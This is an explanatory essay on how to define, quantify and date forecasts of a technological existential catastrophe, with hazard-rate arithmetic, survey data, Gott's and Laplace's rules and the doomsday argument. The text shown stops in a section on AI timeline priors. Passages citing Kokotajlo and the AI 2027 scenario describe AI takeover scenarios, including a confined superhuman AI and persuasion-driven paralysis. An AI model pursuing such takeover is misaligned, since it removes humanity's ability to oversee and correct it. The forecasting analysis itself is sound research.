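# Forecasting when a technological existential catastrophe would happen: how to build and justify a window of 25 to 75 years

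## What a forecast of "25 to 75 years" claims

People who forecast existential catastrophes try to estimate the probability, and sometimes the date, of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use, traced the first man-made risk of this kind to the first atomic explosion, which some of the bomb's builders feared might ignite the atmosphere (*Existential Risks*, 2002). The list of possible causes has since grown to include engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI), and some forecasters now give a range of years. A typical forecast is that technology will destroy or permanently cripple humanity in 25 to 75 years, which means between 2051 and 2101 if counted from 2026.

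A forecast of "25 to 75 years" is less definite than it sounds. Two people could both accept it while one puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the other at 2%, and they might have different events in mind.

### The event

Bostrom's definition covers any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord more briefly defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. By "potential" he means the value of the best futures that humanity could still realistically reach. His book of the same name (Ord, 2020) sorts these catastrophes by the kind of future that becomes unavoidable: a world without humans, a world without civilisation,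 or a civilisation permanently stuck in a terrible form.

Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. If a war leaves 50 million people alive and their descendants never rebuild an advanced society, an existential catastrophe has happened even though humanity is not extinct. An existential catastrophe also may not look like a disaster or kill anyone. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's example of a world that irrevocably gives up further technological progress.

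Writers often blur the difference. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, gives Bostrom's broad definition and then treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable. The choice of event can change the estimate a great deal. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reports that Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those same ten years. Neither figure is a probability of extinction, and neither is tied to a calendar date, because the ten years start when somebody builds the AI.

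How much potential must be lost for a catastrophe to count as existential is partly a matter of taste. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, works with the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value (its value averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). She suggests 90% as the fraction, but says 50% would also be reasonable. A forecaster who counts losses of 50% or more will estimate a higher risk than one who counts only losses of 90% or more, even if they agree on how likely each outcome is.

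### The probabilities

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe before the end of 2200. That 20% is the total risk, or the probability that the catastrophe happens at any time before a stated end date.

The cumulative probability is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by a given date. This forecaster might put it at 2% by the start of 2051, 18% by the start of 2101 and 20% by the end of 2200.

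The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. A constant hazard rate of about 0.36% a year between 2051 and 2101 would raise the cumulative probability from 2% to 18%. The hazard rate is easily confused with the probability, seen from today, that the event happens in that year. At a steady hazard rate of 3%, the chance of catastrophe next year is 3%. The fiftieth year has the same hazard rate, but the chance that the catastrophe happens in that year is only about 0.7%, because it will probably have happened already.

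The end date of a forecast matters as much as the percentage. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to set the probability of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no end date. If the hazard rate is constant, a 25% probability over a century means a risk of about 0.29% a year, ten times the annual risk if the same probability is spread over a thousand years.

A conditional window is a date window that assumes the catastrophe happens. The forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2200, including a 16% chance that it happens between 2051 and 2101. So if the catastrophe happens by the end of 2200, there is an 80% chance that it falls inside the window.

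Many dated forecasts mishandle the other 80 percentage points, which are the probability that no catastrophe happens before 2201. Someone asked when the catastrophe will happen may draw a curve over calendar years with its middle at 2076. If the whole area under the curve is 100%, they have committed themselves to a total risk of 100%, quite possibly without meaning to, because they did not reserve the necessary probability for "never".

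Greaves points out that humanity cannot last for ever, because the universe will eventually stop supporting life, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. "Never" therefore means that humanity does not lose its potential before then. It is also narrower than "not by 2200", so the forecaster's 80 points might divide into 5 for a catastrophe in some later century and 75 for none at all.

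An 80% interval runs from the year when the cumulative probability of catastrophe reaches 10% to the year when it reaches 90%. If a forecaster puts the risk at 20% by 2200 and another 5% afterwards, the cumulative probability never exceeds 25%, which is too low to give an end year for the interval or a median date. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe is less than 90% likely ever to happen can give an 80% interval only by assuming that it will happen.

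### Four things the words could mean

One natural reading of "25 to 75 years" is an 80% interval, given that the catastrophe happens. On this reading, a tenth of the risk falls before 2051 and a tenth after 2101, but the interval does not specify the total risk. The table applies this reading to three invented values for the total risk, all with an end date of 2200.

| Total risk by the end of 2200 | Before 2051 | 2051 to 2101 | After 2101, by the end of 2200 | Later or never |
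|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 20% | 2% | 16% | 2% | 80% |
| 90% | 9% | 72% | 9% | 10% |

All three forecasters have the same conditional window and could describe it as "25 to 75 years", but their probabilities of a catastrophe between 2051 and 2101 differ by a factor of 45.

A forecaster might instead mean that the hazard rate is highest in those decades. This claim is weaker than it looks, because a catastrophe could still be more likely to happen outside the window. If the hazard rate is 0.2% a year until 2051, 0.3% from 2051 to 2101, and 0.2% again until the end of 2200, every year inside the window is more dangerous than any year outside it. Yet the total risk by the end of 2200 is about 33%, and only about 40% of that risk falls inside the window.

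Saying that the risk is negligible outside the range is a much stronger claim. It requires one argument that nothing can destroy humanity before 2051, and another that the danger drops close to zero after 2101 and stays there (the "time of perils" hypothesis). An 80% interval supports neither conclusion, and in the bottom row of the table the chance of a catastrophe before 2051 is 9%, which few people would call negligible.

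Sometimes the range is only a planning horizon, the period somebody has decided to prepare for, and implies no probability. Planning horizons are fairly easy to mistake for forecasts of timing, and Ord's best-known number could easily be misread this way. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave one in six as his best guess of the chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact. He used a century because it is a convenient unit for adding up risks. The estimate doesn't imply that the danger begins or ends with the century, or show how the risk is spread within it.

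### A complete statement

A forecaster can rule out most of these confusions in two sentences:

> The probability that *the event* happens by *the end date* is *the total risk*. Of that risk, *one share* falls before the window, *another* inside it and *the rest* after it.

With invented numbers, it might read:

> There is a 12% probability that humanity will pass the point of no return to an existential catastrophe by the end of 2200. Of that risk, 15% falls before 2051, 60% between 2051 and 2101, and 25% after 2101.

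Multiplying out gives a 1.8% chance of catastrophe before the window, 7.2% inside it and 3% after it, which leaves 88% for still later or never. The window holds 60% of the risk in those three periods, so it is not an 80% interval, which is fine as long as the forecaster states the share.

A forecaster should also say whether the probability allows for people acting to reduce the danger. Ord's one in six does. He told Wiblin and Koehler that his figure would be about one in three if the world mostly kept ignoring these risks, so a reader who confuses the two would misjudge the probability by a factor of about two. He expects the world to react as the technologies mature and near misses become hard to overlook. He also finds "business as usual" difficult to define. That is a reason to prefer the plain probability, which already includes the forecaster's expectations about human behaviour.

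### Which moment the date refers to

The invented statement above dates the point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent the catastrophe. The obvious alternative is to date the death of the last person, which can come much later.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for the earlier moment in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020). People working to reduce the risks from AI often chose careers by asking how soon AI might take over, since a plan that pays off too late is useless. Kokotajlo replied that "too late" could arrive years before any AI held political control of the world. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, rival developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger.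 The AI might then take years to conquer the world, but the outcome would be settled before it began. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, and public debate has become so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take a warning seriously.

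Ord builds the same idea into his definition. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, whether or not anyone has died yet. For an asteroid, that is the last moment at which a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked. In a hypothetical case, an asteroid will hit in 2110, deflecting it takes twenty years of preparation, and the last survivors starve in 2125. The point of no return is 2090, so a forecast of 2051 to 2101 is right under Ord's definition. The same forecast would be wrong if the catastrophe were dated by the last death, which comes 35 years later and well outside the window.

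The gap may be shorter with AI. 80,000 Hours describes *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, as a path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) by 2027 and to AI takeover by 2030. A forecaster could date "the AI catastrophe" in that scenario to 2027, 2030 or a year in between.

In other cases the gap has no obvious limit. Ord's estimates for climate change include any point of no return reached within the next hundred years, however long the effects take. Bostrom's category of "whimpers" includes civilisations that lose everything of value over a very long time, on a course that near-term choices may already have fixed. A permanent dictatorship might keep its subjects alive for as long as the Earth can support them.

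In Greaves's example of a point of no return, a dictatorship takes over the world and its AI technology makes it impossible to overthrow, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still rationally hopes for a successful revolt. Even if they later discover the truth, Greaves dates the catastrophe from the takeover and treats the discovery only as evidence of it. This is a problem for forecasters, because a point of no return can be the right event to date and still be very hard to observe.

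The date of a catastrophe also depends on how far back in the chain of causes we look. If any event that leads to the loss of humanity's future counts as the catastrophe, the date can be absurdly early. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road, which through an unforeseeable chain of effects brings about a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. Few people would date the catastrophe to the road crossing. One solution, which Greaves favours, is to date it to when the future's expected value collapses. This rules out the road crossing, because helping a stranger across a road doesn't change that expected value.

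Kokotajlo's wording raises a smaller problem. The day he tries to date is when people working on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it *significantly*, which could come before prevention becomes impossible. The world might also get lucky after they lose that ability, in which case there would be no existential catastrophe to assign a date to.

Kokotajlo doubts that the catastrophe must happen on a single day. Influence over the future might decline over several years, and he allows that the decline may already have begun. A forecaster who takes this seriously needs a threshold for dating the catastrophe. Suppose humanity's chance of keeping its potential is 90% in 2030 and falls by three percentage points a year until it reaches zero in 2060. If the catastrophe happens in the year that chance drops below 50%, its date is 2044, seven years before the window opens, but a threshold of 10% moves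 the date to 2057, inside the window.

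## Converting a total risk into a spread of dates

After choosing an event and which moment of it to date, a forecaster still has to spread the total risk over the years. The arithmetic is short and uses survival, the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by a given date.

### From one year to a century

Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year. Humanity has a 99% chance of getting through the first year. The chance of getting through two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, because humanity has to survive the first year and then the second. The chance of surviving a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is 36.6%, so the cumulative probability of catastrophe is 63.4%. With h for the hazard rate and T for the number of years:

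> cumulative probability = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the hazard changes from year to year, we multiply together each year's own chance of survival and subtract the result from 1.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use the same 1% example to describe two tempting shortcuts. Adding up the hundred yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high because it counts the full risk of late years that humanity may never reach. Averaging the yearly risks gives 1%, which is too low because it is the risk for a single year, not the whole century.

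Adding does little harm when the risk is small. A hazard of 0.1% a year compounds to 9.5% over a century, and adding gives 10%. With large risks the error is serious. Someone who believes in a 90% risk over a century and divides by 100 gets 0.9% a year, which compounds to only about 60%. The right hazard is about 2.3%, and the way to find it is to run the formula backwards, with P for the cumulative probability:

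> h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

### One in six, spread evenly

Ord's estimate of one in six over a century leaves a survival probability of five in six. The hundredth root of 5/6 is about 0.9982, so a constant hazard would be about 0.18% a year. At that rate, the cumulative probability is 4.5% after 25 years, 12.8% after 75 and 16.7% after 100. Years 25 to 75 account for 8.3 percentage points, almost exactly half of the century's risk.

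This result is a problem for anyone who presents "25 to 75 years" as a finding. A person with no opinion about timing could spread Ord's figure evenly over the century and truthfully report a 50% chance that the catastrophe, if it comes within the century, comes in 25 to 75 years, simply because that window covers half the years. The first fifty years would hold 52% of the risk and the last fifty 48%.

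The result hardly depends on Ord's total of one in six. With a total risk of 2% or 50%, an even spread still puts about half of it in the window. Only a very high total changes this. At 90%, the first 25 years hold 49% of the risk and the window 43%, because the catastrophe would probably have happened before the later years. This matters because Ord warned readers, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, that his numbers are meant to give only the right order of magnitude. He has also reassessed individual risks since 2020. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

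The end date matters more. If the same 0.18% a year continues from 2026 to the end of 2200, the total risk is 27% and the window's share of it drops to about 30%.

Ord doesn't think the risk is spread evenly over the century. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not really think either of the two largest risks, AI and engineered pandemics, could strike in the next year, though both could well do so within a hundred years. He also thinks humanity can survive only a handful of centuries at the present level of danger, so it must either reduce the risk or succumb to it. These views imply that the hazard changes over time, but we can't tell when it changes from a total for the century.

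### What the shape of the hazard does to the window

The table shows four ways to spread a total risk of one in six across the hundred years from the start of 2026. The last column gives the 80% interval, assuming the catastrophe happens within those hundred years. Shares are rounded, so some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

| Yearly hazard | Share before 2051 | Share from 2051 to 2101 | Share after 2101 | 80% interval |
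|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.18% | 27% | 50% | 23% | 2035 to 2115 |
| Rises steadily from zero to 0.36% | 7% | 52% | 42% | 2056 to 2120 |
| Rises from zero to 0.36% in 2076, then falls back to zero | 14% | 75% | 12% | 2047 to 2102 |
| 0.07% until 2051, 0.29% until 2101, then 0.08% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 2051 to 2101 |

A steadily rising hazard moves risk out of the early decades, but almost all of it goes to the end of the century, so the window contains only slightly more risk than it would under a constant hazard. An argument that technology grows more dangerous every decade therefore supports an opening date but not a closing date. To concentrate the risk between 2051 and 2101, a forecaster has to argue that the hazard rises and later falls. Even in the third row, where the hazard is zero at both ends of the century, a quarter of the risk falls outside the window.

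If the total risk is small and the hazard inside the window is k times the hazard outside it, a 50-year window in a 100-year forecast holds about k/(k + 1) of the risk. The window therefore holds two-thirds of the risk if the hazard inside is twice as high, and 80% if it is four times as high. If the forecast runs to the end of 2200, 125 years fall outside the window instead of 50, and the hazard inside has to be about ten times as high for the window to hold 80%. Many people who name a range of dates have implied a factor of ten, though few would propose one explicitly.

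Economists have modelled several of these shapes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models extinction risk in a world run by transformative AI (AI able to change civilisation). In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth in consumption adds the same amount to the hazard each year, as in the second row of the table. In another, the hazard rises towards a ceiling and is nearly constant once it gets close. Neither version gives a reason for the window to close. That requires something like the "Kuznets curve" in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), where the hazard can fall after a rise because people become willing to pay more for safety as they grow richer.

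### Recovering the hazard from a cumulative forecast

Forecasters seldom state a hazard rate. More often they give cumulative probabilities for a few dates, and we can work out the hazard from how far survival drops between one date and the next:

> average hazard between two dates = 1 − [(1 − later probability) / (1 − earlier probability)]^(1/years between them)

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applies this formula to forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. Subject experts' median forecasts of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The probability that this hasn't happened therefore falls from 0.9878 in 2030 to 0.92 in 2050, a ratio of 0.931. The twentieth root of that ratio is about 0.9965, so the hazard is about 0.35% a year. The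 same steps give 0.18% a year before 2030 and 0.05% a year after 2050.

So the hazard in these forecasts rises and then falls, as a date window requires. Clancy treats this pattern as weak evidence, because only 14 of the experts worked on biosecurity and most of the changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians. Superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts, gave much flatter answers of 0.04%, then 0.06%, then 0.05% a year.

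A hazard calculated this way is only an average over the gap between two dates, so we can't tell from the experts' medians when the danger rises between 2030 and 2050. Clancy models the change as a sudden jump and so has to pick a year for it. With the raw medians, a jump in 2030 implies a hazard of 0.35% a year from then on, but if the hazard stays at 0.18% until 2045, it has to jump to about 0.89% to reach the same 8% total risk by 2050. Clancy chose 2037 for the experts, partly because any year from 2030 to 2040 gives a roughly similar rate.

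Asking forecasters for cumulative probabilities at the window's edges, 2051 and 2101, avoids having to assume how the hazard changes over time. The difference between the two figures is the risk within the window. If the figures are for 2040 and 2120 instead, someone has to guess how the risk is distributed between those years.

### Nuclear war, as forecast in 1997

Forecasts with several long horizons are rare. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues asked 34 people how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. A single weapon aimed at a military or civilian target counted, though a warning shot did not, so the event falls far short of an existential catastrophe. Eleven of the forecasters counted as experts because they had written on nuclear weapons or proliferation. The table gives the mean answers and the yearly hazard they imply for the period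 since the previous date.

| By | Experts' mean | Implied hazard | Other forecasters' mean | Implied hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 2022 | 11% | 0.4% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 2047 | 29% | 0.9% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 2097 | 40% | 0.3% | 42% | 0.4% |

The yearly hazard implied by the experts' answers more than doubles after 2022, then drops by almost two-thirds after 2047. If we assume it is constant from 2047 to 2097, years 25 to 75 contain about 59% of the century's risk, compared with 50% for a constant hazard with the same total. The question did not ask for yearly hazards, and the peak between 2022 and 2047 appears only when we calculate them, so the experts may not have expected those years to be especially dangerous.

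It is also fragile. The experts' answers for 50 years had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so with eleven people the mean has a standard error of about 8 points. If that mean had been 22% instead of 29%, the hazard would be flat at about 0.5% a year for the whole century. (The same people answered for every horizon, so their errors are probably linked, and this is only a rough check.)

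The answer scale made things worse because forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and had to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. For the first decade, the experts' mean was 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points, which means about half of them answered zero and half answered 10%. Those answers imply hazards of zero and about 1.1% a year, so no expert's answer implies the 0.5% in the table.

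Averaging forecasts can even create a trend that none of the forecasters believes in. If an optimist thinks the hazard is 0.1% a year for ever and a pessimist thinks it is 3% a year for ever, the averages of their cumulative probabilities at 10, 25, 50 and 100 years are 14%, 28%, 42% and 52%. Under the formula, those averages imply a hazard of 1.5% a year in the first decade, then 1.2%, then 0.8%, then 0.4%. The hazard seems to fall by more than two-thirds, though both forecasters think it is constant. This happens because the pessimist's probability climbs quickly and then has little room left to grow, so the later increases come more and more from the optimist. Some of the early drop in the non-experts' column may have the same cause, since their answers for the first decade varied widely.

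One person who is unsure of the hazard is in the same position as the imaginary pair. A reader commenting on Ismam's *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov* makes this point about Ord, whose estimates include uncertainty about the hazard. Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the hazard is low, so a model that treats the hazard as known will overstate how fast risk builds up after a run of such years. It is legitimate for the estimated hazard to fall for this reason, but the fall starts in the first year. It shifts risk towards the present, so it doesn't support a window that opens in 2051.

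### Forecasts that barely grow with time

People also tend to change their estimates too little when the period gets longer. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of some event at 50% within 5 years, 60% within 10 and 60% within 25. These estimates imply a hazard of 13% a year for the first five years, about 4% for the next five, and zero after that. The forecaster is therefore saying, probably without meaning to, that if the event has not happened by year 10, it cannot happen in the following fifteen years.

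The evidence for this habit comes from the study's other questions, about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Most forecasters who gave a probability of 10% or more for five years gave lower probabilities for 10 and 25 years than compounding would produce. The proliferation experts' answers were closest to compounding. Compounding still fit people's answers better than simple addition did, with an average error of 8 percentage points compared with 10.

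A low later figure can be reasonable if the forecaster expects the hazard to fall, in which case the constant-hazard formula is the wrong standard. Tetlock and colleagues accept that such periods may exist but do not think 1997 to 2022 was one of them. A useful test is to convert the forecast into yearly hazards and ask the forecaster to defend the drop. Someone who can't defend it has anchored on the short-term figure, and the resulting date window will be too early.

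Tetlock and colleagues recommend a different question format for later studies. The forecaster first says whether a nuclear weapon will ever be used in combat and then, assuming one will be, gives the dates by which its use becomes 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% likely. This separates the total risk from the conditional window and avoids a scale with no options between zero and 10%.

### One set of forecasts, several shapes

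A single cumulative probability, however carefully estimated, doesn't determine how the hazard changes over time. The first three rows of the earlier table all give a risk of one in six by the start of 2126. Over a thousand years, the risk is 84% if the hazard stays constant and 17% if it falls back to zero and stays there. If the hazard keeps rising, catastrophe is practically certain.

Sepulveda-Jimenez did a more elaborate version of this exercise, asking how likely civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. He compared a time-of-perils model, a model in which civilisation moves at random between stages and several competing risks could end it, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. He conditioned the analysis on forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the tournament that Clancy used. The median probability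 of collapse ranged from about 1% to about 49%. This spread was wider than the uncertainty within any of the models and came almost entirely from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for such a long horizon mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions and should not be read as a measurement.

The shape still matters a good deal within the century, although the models have less time to diverge in a window that closes in 2101 than over a thousand years, which is an extreme test. In the earlier table, with the total fixed at one in six, the share of risk before 2051 ranged from 7% to 27%, and the share after 2101 from 10% to 42%. More precise forecasts of extinction by 2100 would not narrow either range, because they constrain the total but not the timing. The forecaster needs separate evidence for when the hazard rises and for when it falls.

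## Baselines from elapsed time and trend lines

The easiest evidence to get about timing is how long humanity has gone without a catastrophe. A baseline is a forecast built only on elapsed time or past frequency, with no account of causes. Baselines are a useful check on more ambitious forecasts, but none of the common ones gives a reason to single out years 25 to 75.

### Gott's rule

The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed the best-known method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Under the Copernican principle, observers assume they are not observing at a special moment unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

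If you come across something at a random moment in its life, the fraction of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so there is a 95% chance that it lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. Gott's 95% range for the time still to come therefore runs from 1/39 of the time elapsed, if 97.5% has passed, to 39 times the time elapsed, if 2.5% has passed (97.5 divided by 2.5 is 39).

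The same reasoning gives a probability for any remaining duration. Something that has lasted T years will last at least F more only if the elapsed fraction is no greater than T/(T + F). Every fraction is equally likely, so:

> chance of lasting at least F more years = T / (T + F)

Using an age of about 200,000 years for our species, Gott estimated that we have between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left, which gives a total lifetime of 0.2 million to 8 million years.

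A forecaster worried about technology might prefer to start in 1945, with the first nuclear weapons. Then T is 81, and the 95% range for the remaining time runs from about 2 years to about 3,160. The chance of lasting 25 more years is 81/106, or 76.4%, and the chance of lasting 75 is 81/156, or 51.9%. The probability that the end comes is therefore about 24% before 2051, 24% between 2051 and 2101, and 52% after 2101. If we count only the risk up to the end of 2200, it divides almost evenly, with 34% before the window, 36% inside it and 30% after it.

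The rule implies a hazard rate of 1/(T + F). The rate starts at 1.2% a year and falls to 0.9% by 2051 and 0.6% by 2101, because each year of survival adds a little evidence of durability. The next year is therefore always the most likely single year for the end, and the most likely fifty-year window is the one that starts today, with a probability of 38%.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reported testing his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his original paper came out. His 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided. That is a success, but the rule should do well on any large group observed on an arbitrary date, because the group will contain roughly the right mix of newcomers and veterans. The ranges are also very wide. For a leader four years into the job, the range runs from five more weeks to 156 more years.

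Gott's rule does much worse on a single case we know something about. Under the rule, an 80-year-old woman would have an even chance of reaching 160. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) concluded that the rule contains "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal predictive power Gott claims for it.

### Laplace's rule, and what each rule dates

Laplace's rule of succession uses the number of trials instead of elapsed time. Before any trial, we treat every possible value of the event's probability per trial as equally likely. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). This chance falls after each further trial without the event, so we multiply the successive survival chances to get the probability of getting through F more trials, which is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + F).

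If each year since 1945 counts as a trial, the chance of catastrophe in the next year is 1/83. The chance of surviving 25 more years is 82/107 and of surviving 75 is 82/157, so the chance of a catastrophe within the window is again about 24%. The two formulas differ only by the 1 added to the elapsed time, which hardly matters after 81 years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The two rules estimate the timing of different events, though. Gott's rule estimates when whatever the forecaster has been timing will end. If that is the period in which nuclear weapons exist, it could end with a treaty abolishing them rather than a catastrophe. Laplace's rule estimates when a trial will first produce a success, so it applies to an existential catastrophe if the forecaster has defined a success as one.

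Both formulas take the chance of survival to zero over a long enough future, so they rule out the possibility that the catastrophe never happens. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott is not justified in assuming that humanity will not last for ever. The simplest fix is to treat the shares as conditional on the catastrophe happening and estimate the total risk separately. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the catastrophe ever happens would then put about 5% on 2051 to 2101.

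Another weakness of Laplace's rule is clearest before any trials have taken place, when it gives the event a 50% chance of happening in the first one. For that reason, according to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, it usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events. In August 1945, a forecaster using years as trials would have put the chance of catastrophe within a year at 50%. Using days as trials would have given 99.7%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) offer a correction for this kind of problem in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. After 81 years the choice between days and years makes almost no difference, but for a technology that is only a few years old it can determine the forecast.

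### The choice of starting year

The starting year matters much more than the choice between the two rules. The table applies Gott's rule to four possible starts.

| Counting from | Years elapsed | Before 2051 | 2051 to 2101 | After 2101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.012% | 0.025% | 99.96% |
| Early industrialisation, about 1760 | 266 | 9% | 13% | 78% |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 81 | 24% | 24% | 52% |
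| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 86% | 9% | 5% |

The forecasts in this table vary widely with the starting date, but none concentrates the risk between 2051 and 2101. That window's share of the risk is largest when 43 years have passed since the start, and even then it is only 27%. A more recent start shifts risk to before 2051, and an earlier one shifts it to after 2101. Gott's rule therefore can't produce an 80% window of 25 to 75 years from any starting date.

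In *Apocalypse Now?*, the cosmologist Simpson (2016) argues that it is a mistake to start from nuclear weapons. He compares it to living in Scotland and estimating how many people live to the north of you. The number of people between you and the South Pole is a reasonable guide, but counting only from the Mediterranean, a landmark chosen because it is nearby, gives a number that is far too small. There is always some recent landmark in history, so a forecaster who picks one after the fact will always find that the end is near.

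The obvious reason to start counting in 1945 is that people had no means of destroying themselves before then, so earlier years were not trials. This is a good reason, but it depends on a claim about what could cause a catastrophe. People can also disagree about which technologies are dangerous enough to begin the count, and elapsed time cannot settle that disagreement.

*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (Gwern, 2025) is a parody that takes the problem to an extreme. Users of the internet forum LessWrong had mentioned the doomsday argument 44 times in 16 years, so by Gott's reasoning the mentions should stop around 2041, with a 95% upper limit of 2649. The arithmetic is fine, but there is no reason to think that mentions of an argument on a forum are the right class of things to count.

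### Counting births instead of years

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies similar reasoning to people. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If you have no reason to think you came especially early or late among all the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be in the first 1%. The total number of humans is therefore unlikely to be vastly more than 100 billion.

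Simpson's version of Gott's formula uses births in place of years. If r people have been born so far, the chance that at least B more will be born is r/(r + B). About 140 million people are born each year, which adds 0.14% to the past total. Simpson also allows for the past total being a factor of three too high or too low, and he finds that a risk of 0.2% a year approximates the result well for this century. He puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13% and gives humanity even odds of surviving about another 700 years.

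Gott measures humanity's past in years, so a species that has lasted 200,000 years has even odds of lasting another 200,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 300 because so many of the people who have ever lived were born recently, and neither way of measuring the past is obviously correct. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* reports another purely statistical estimate that differs from both.

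The most common objection to the argument is that a person is more likely to exist at all if there are many people. On that view, your existence favours a long and populous future by exactly as much as your early birth counts against it. Simpson answers that a large number of observers could just as well come from many small civilisations as from one huge one, so favouring more observers in total does not favour a long future for our civilisation. His calculation depends on an assumed distribution of civilisation sizes across the universe, and we have observed only one civilisation.

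Another objection is that someone who used the argument in ancient times would have been badly wrong. Simpson accepts this, and says that any method with 98% confidence should fail for 2% of the people who use it. Other philosophers remain unpersuaded. In *Doomsday rings twice*, for example, Mogensen says the Carter–Leslie version has a "crucial flaw", though he defends a later argument derived from it.

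The weakest step in using the argument to date a catastrophe is converting people to years. The argument limits the number of future births, so if people lived much longer and had far fewer children, those births could be spread over a very long time. Simpson concedes this but notes that the objection no longer applies if we count moments of experience instead of people.

Even if every objection fails, the result is close to a constant yearly risk of extinction. At 0.2% a year, the chance of extinction is about 18% between 2026 and 2126. About half of that, 9%, falls in the window from 2051 to 2101, which covers half of those years.

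### What survival says about natural extinction

Humanity's long survival is strong evidence that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is low. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated how high that risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so they treat higher rates as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, and they think the true rate is likely lower still. If the calculation instead uses the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to about 1 in 870,000.

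Survivors will always look back on a history in which their species did not go extinct, however high the risk was, so that history may understate the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias and judged it unlikely to change their bounds.

At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction over the fifty years from 2051 to 2101 is less than 0.06%. A forecaster who puts the total risk in that window at several per cent must therefore attribute nearly all of it to human activity. Humanity's long survival doesn't show that the risk from human activity is low, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say, because our ancestors survived 200,000 years without nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

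### A baseline for AI

Tom Davidson tried to build a better baseline for one technology in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains the model. Each calendar year is a trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Davidson replaces Laplace's 50% for the first trial with a much smaller figure, which he takes from reference classes, or groups of comparable cases, such as other ambitious technologies that researchers have pursued. With p for the first-trial probability and n for the number of failures:

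> chance of success in the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n)

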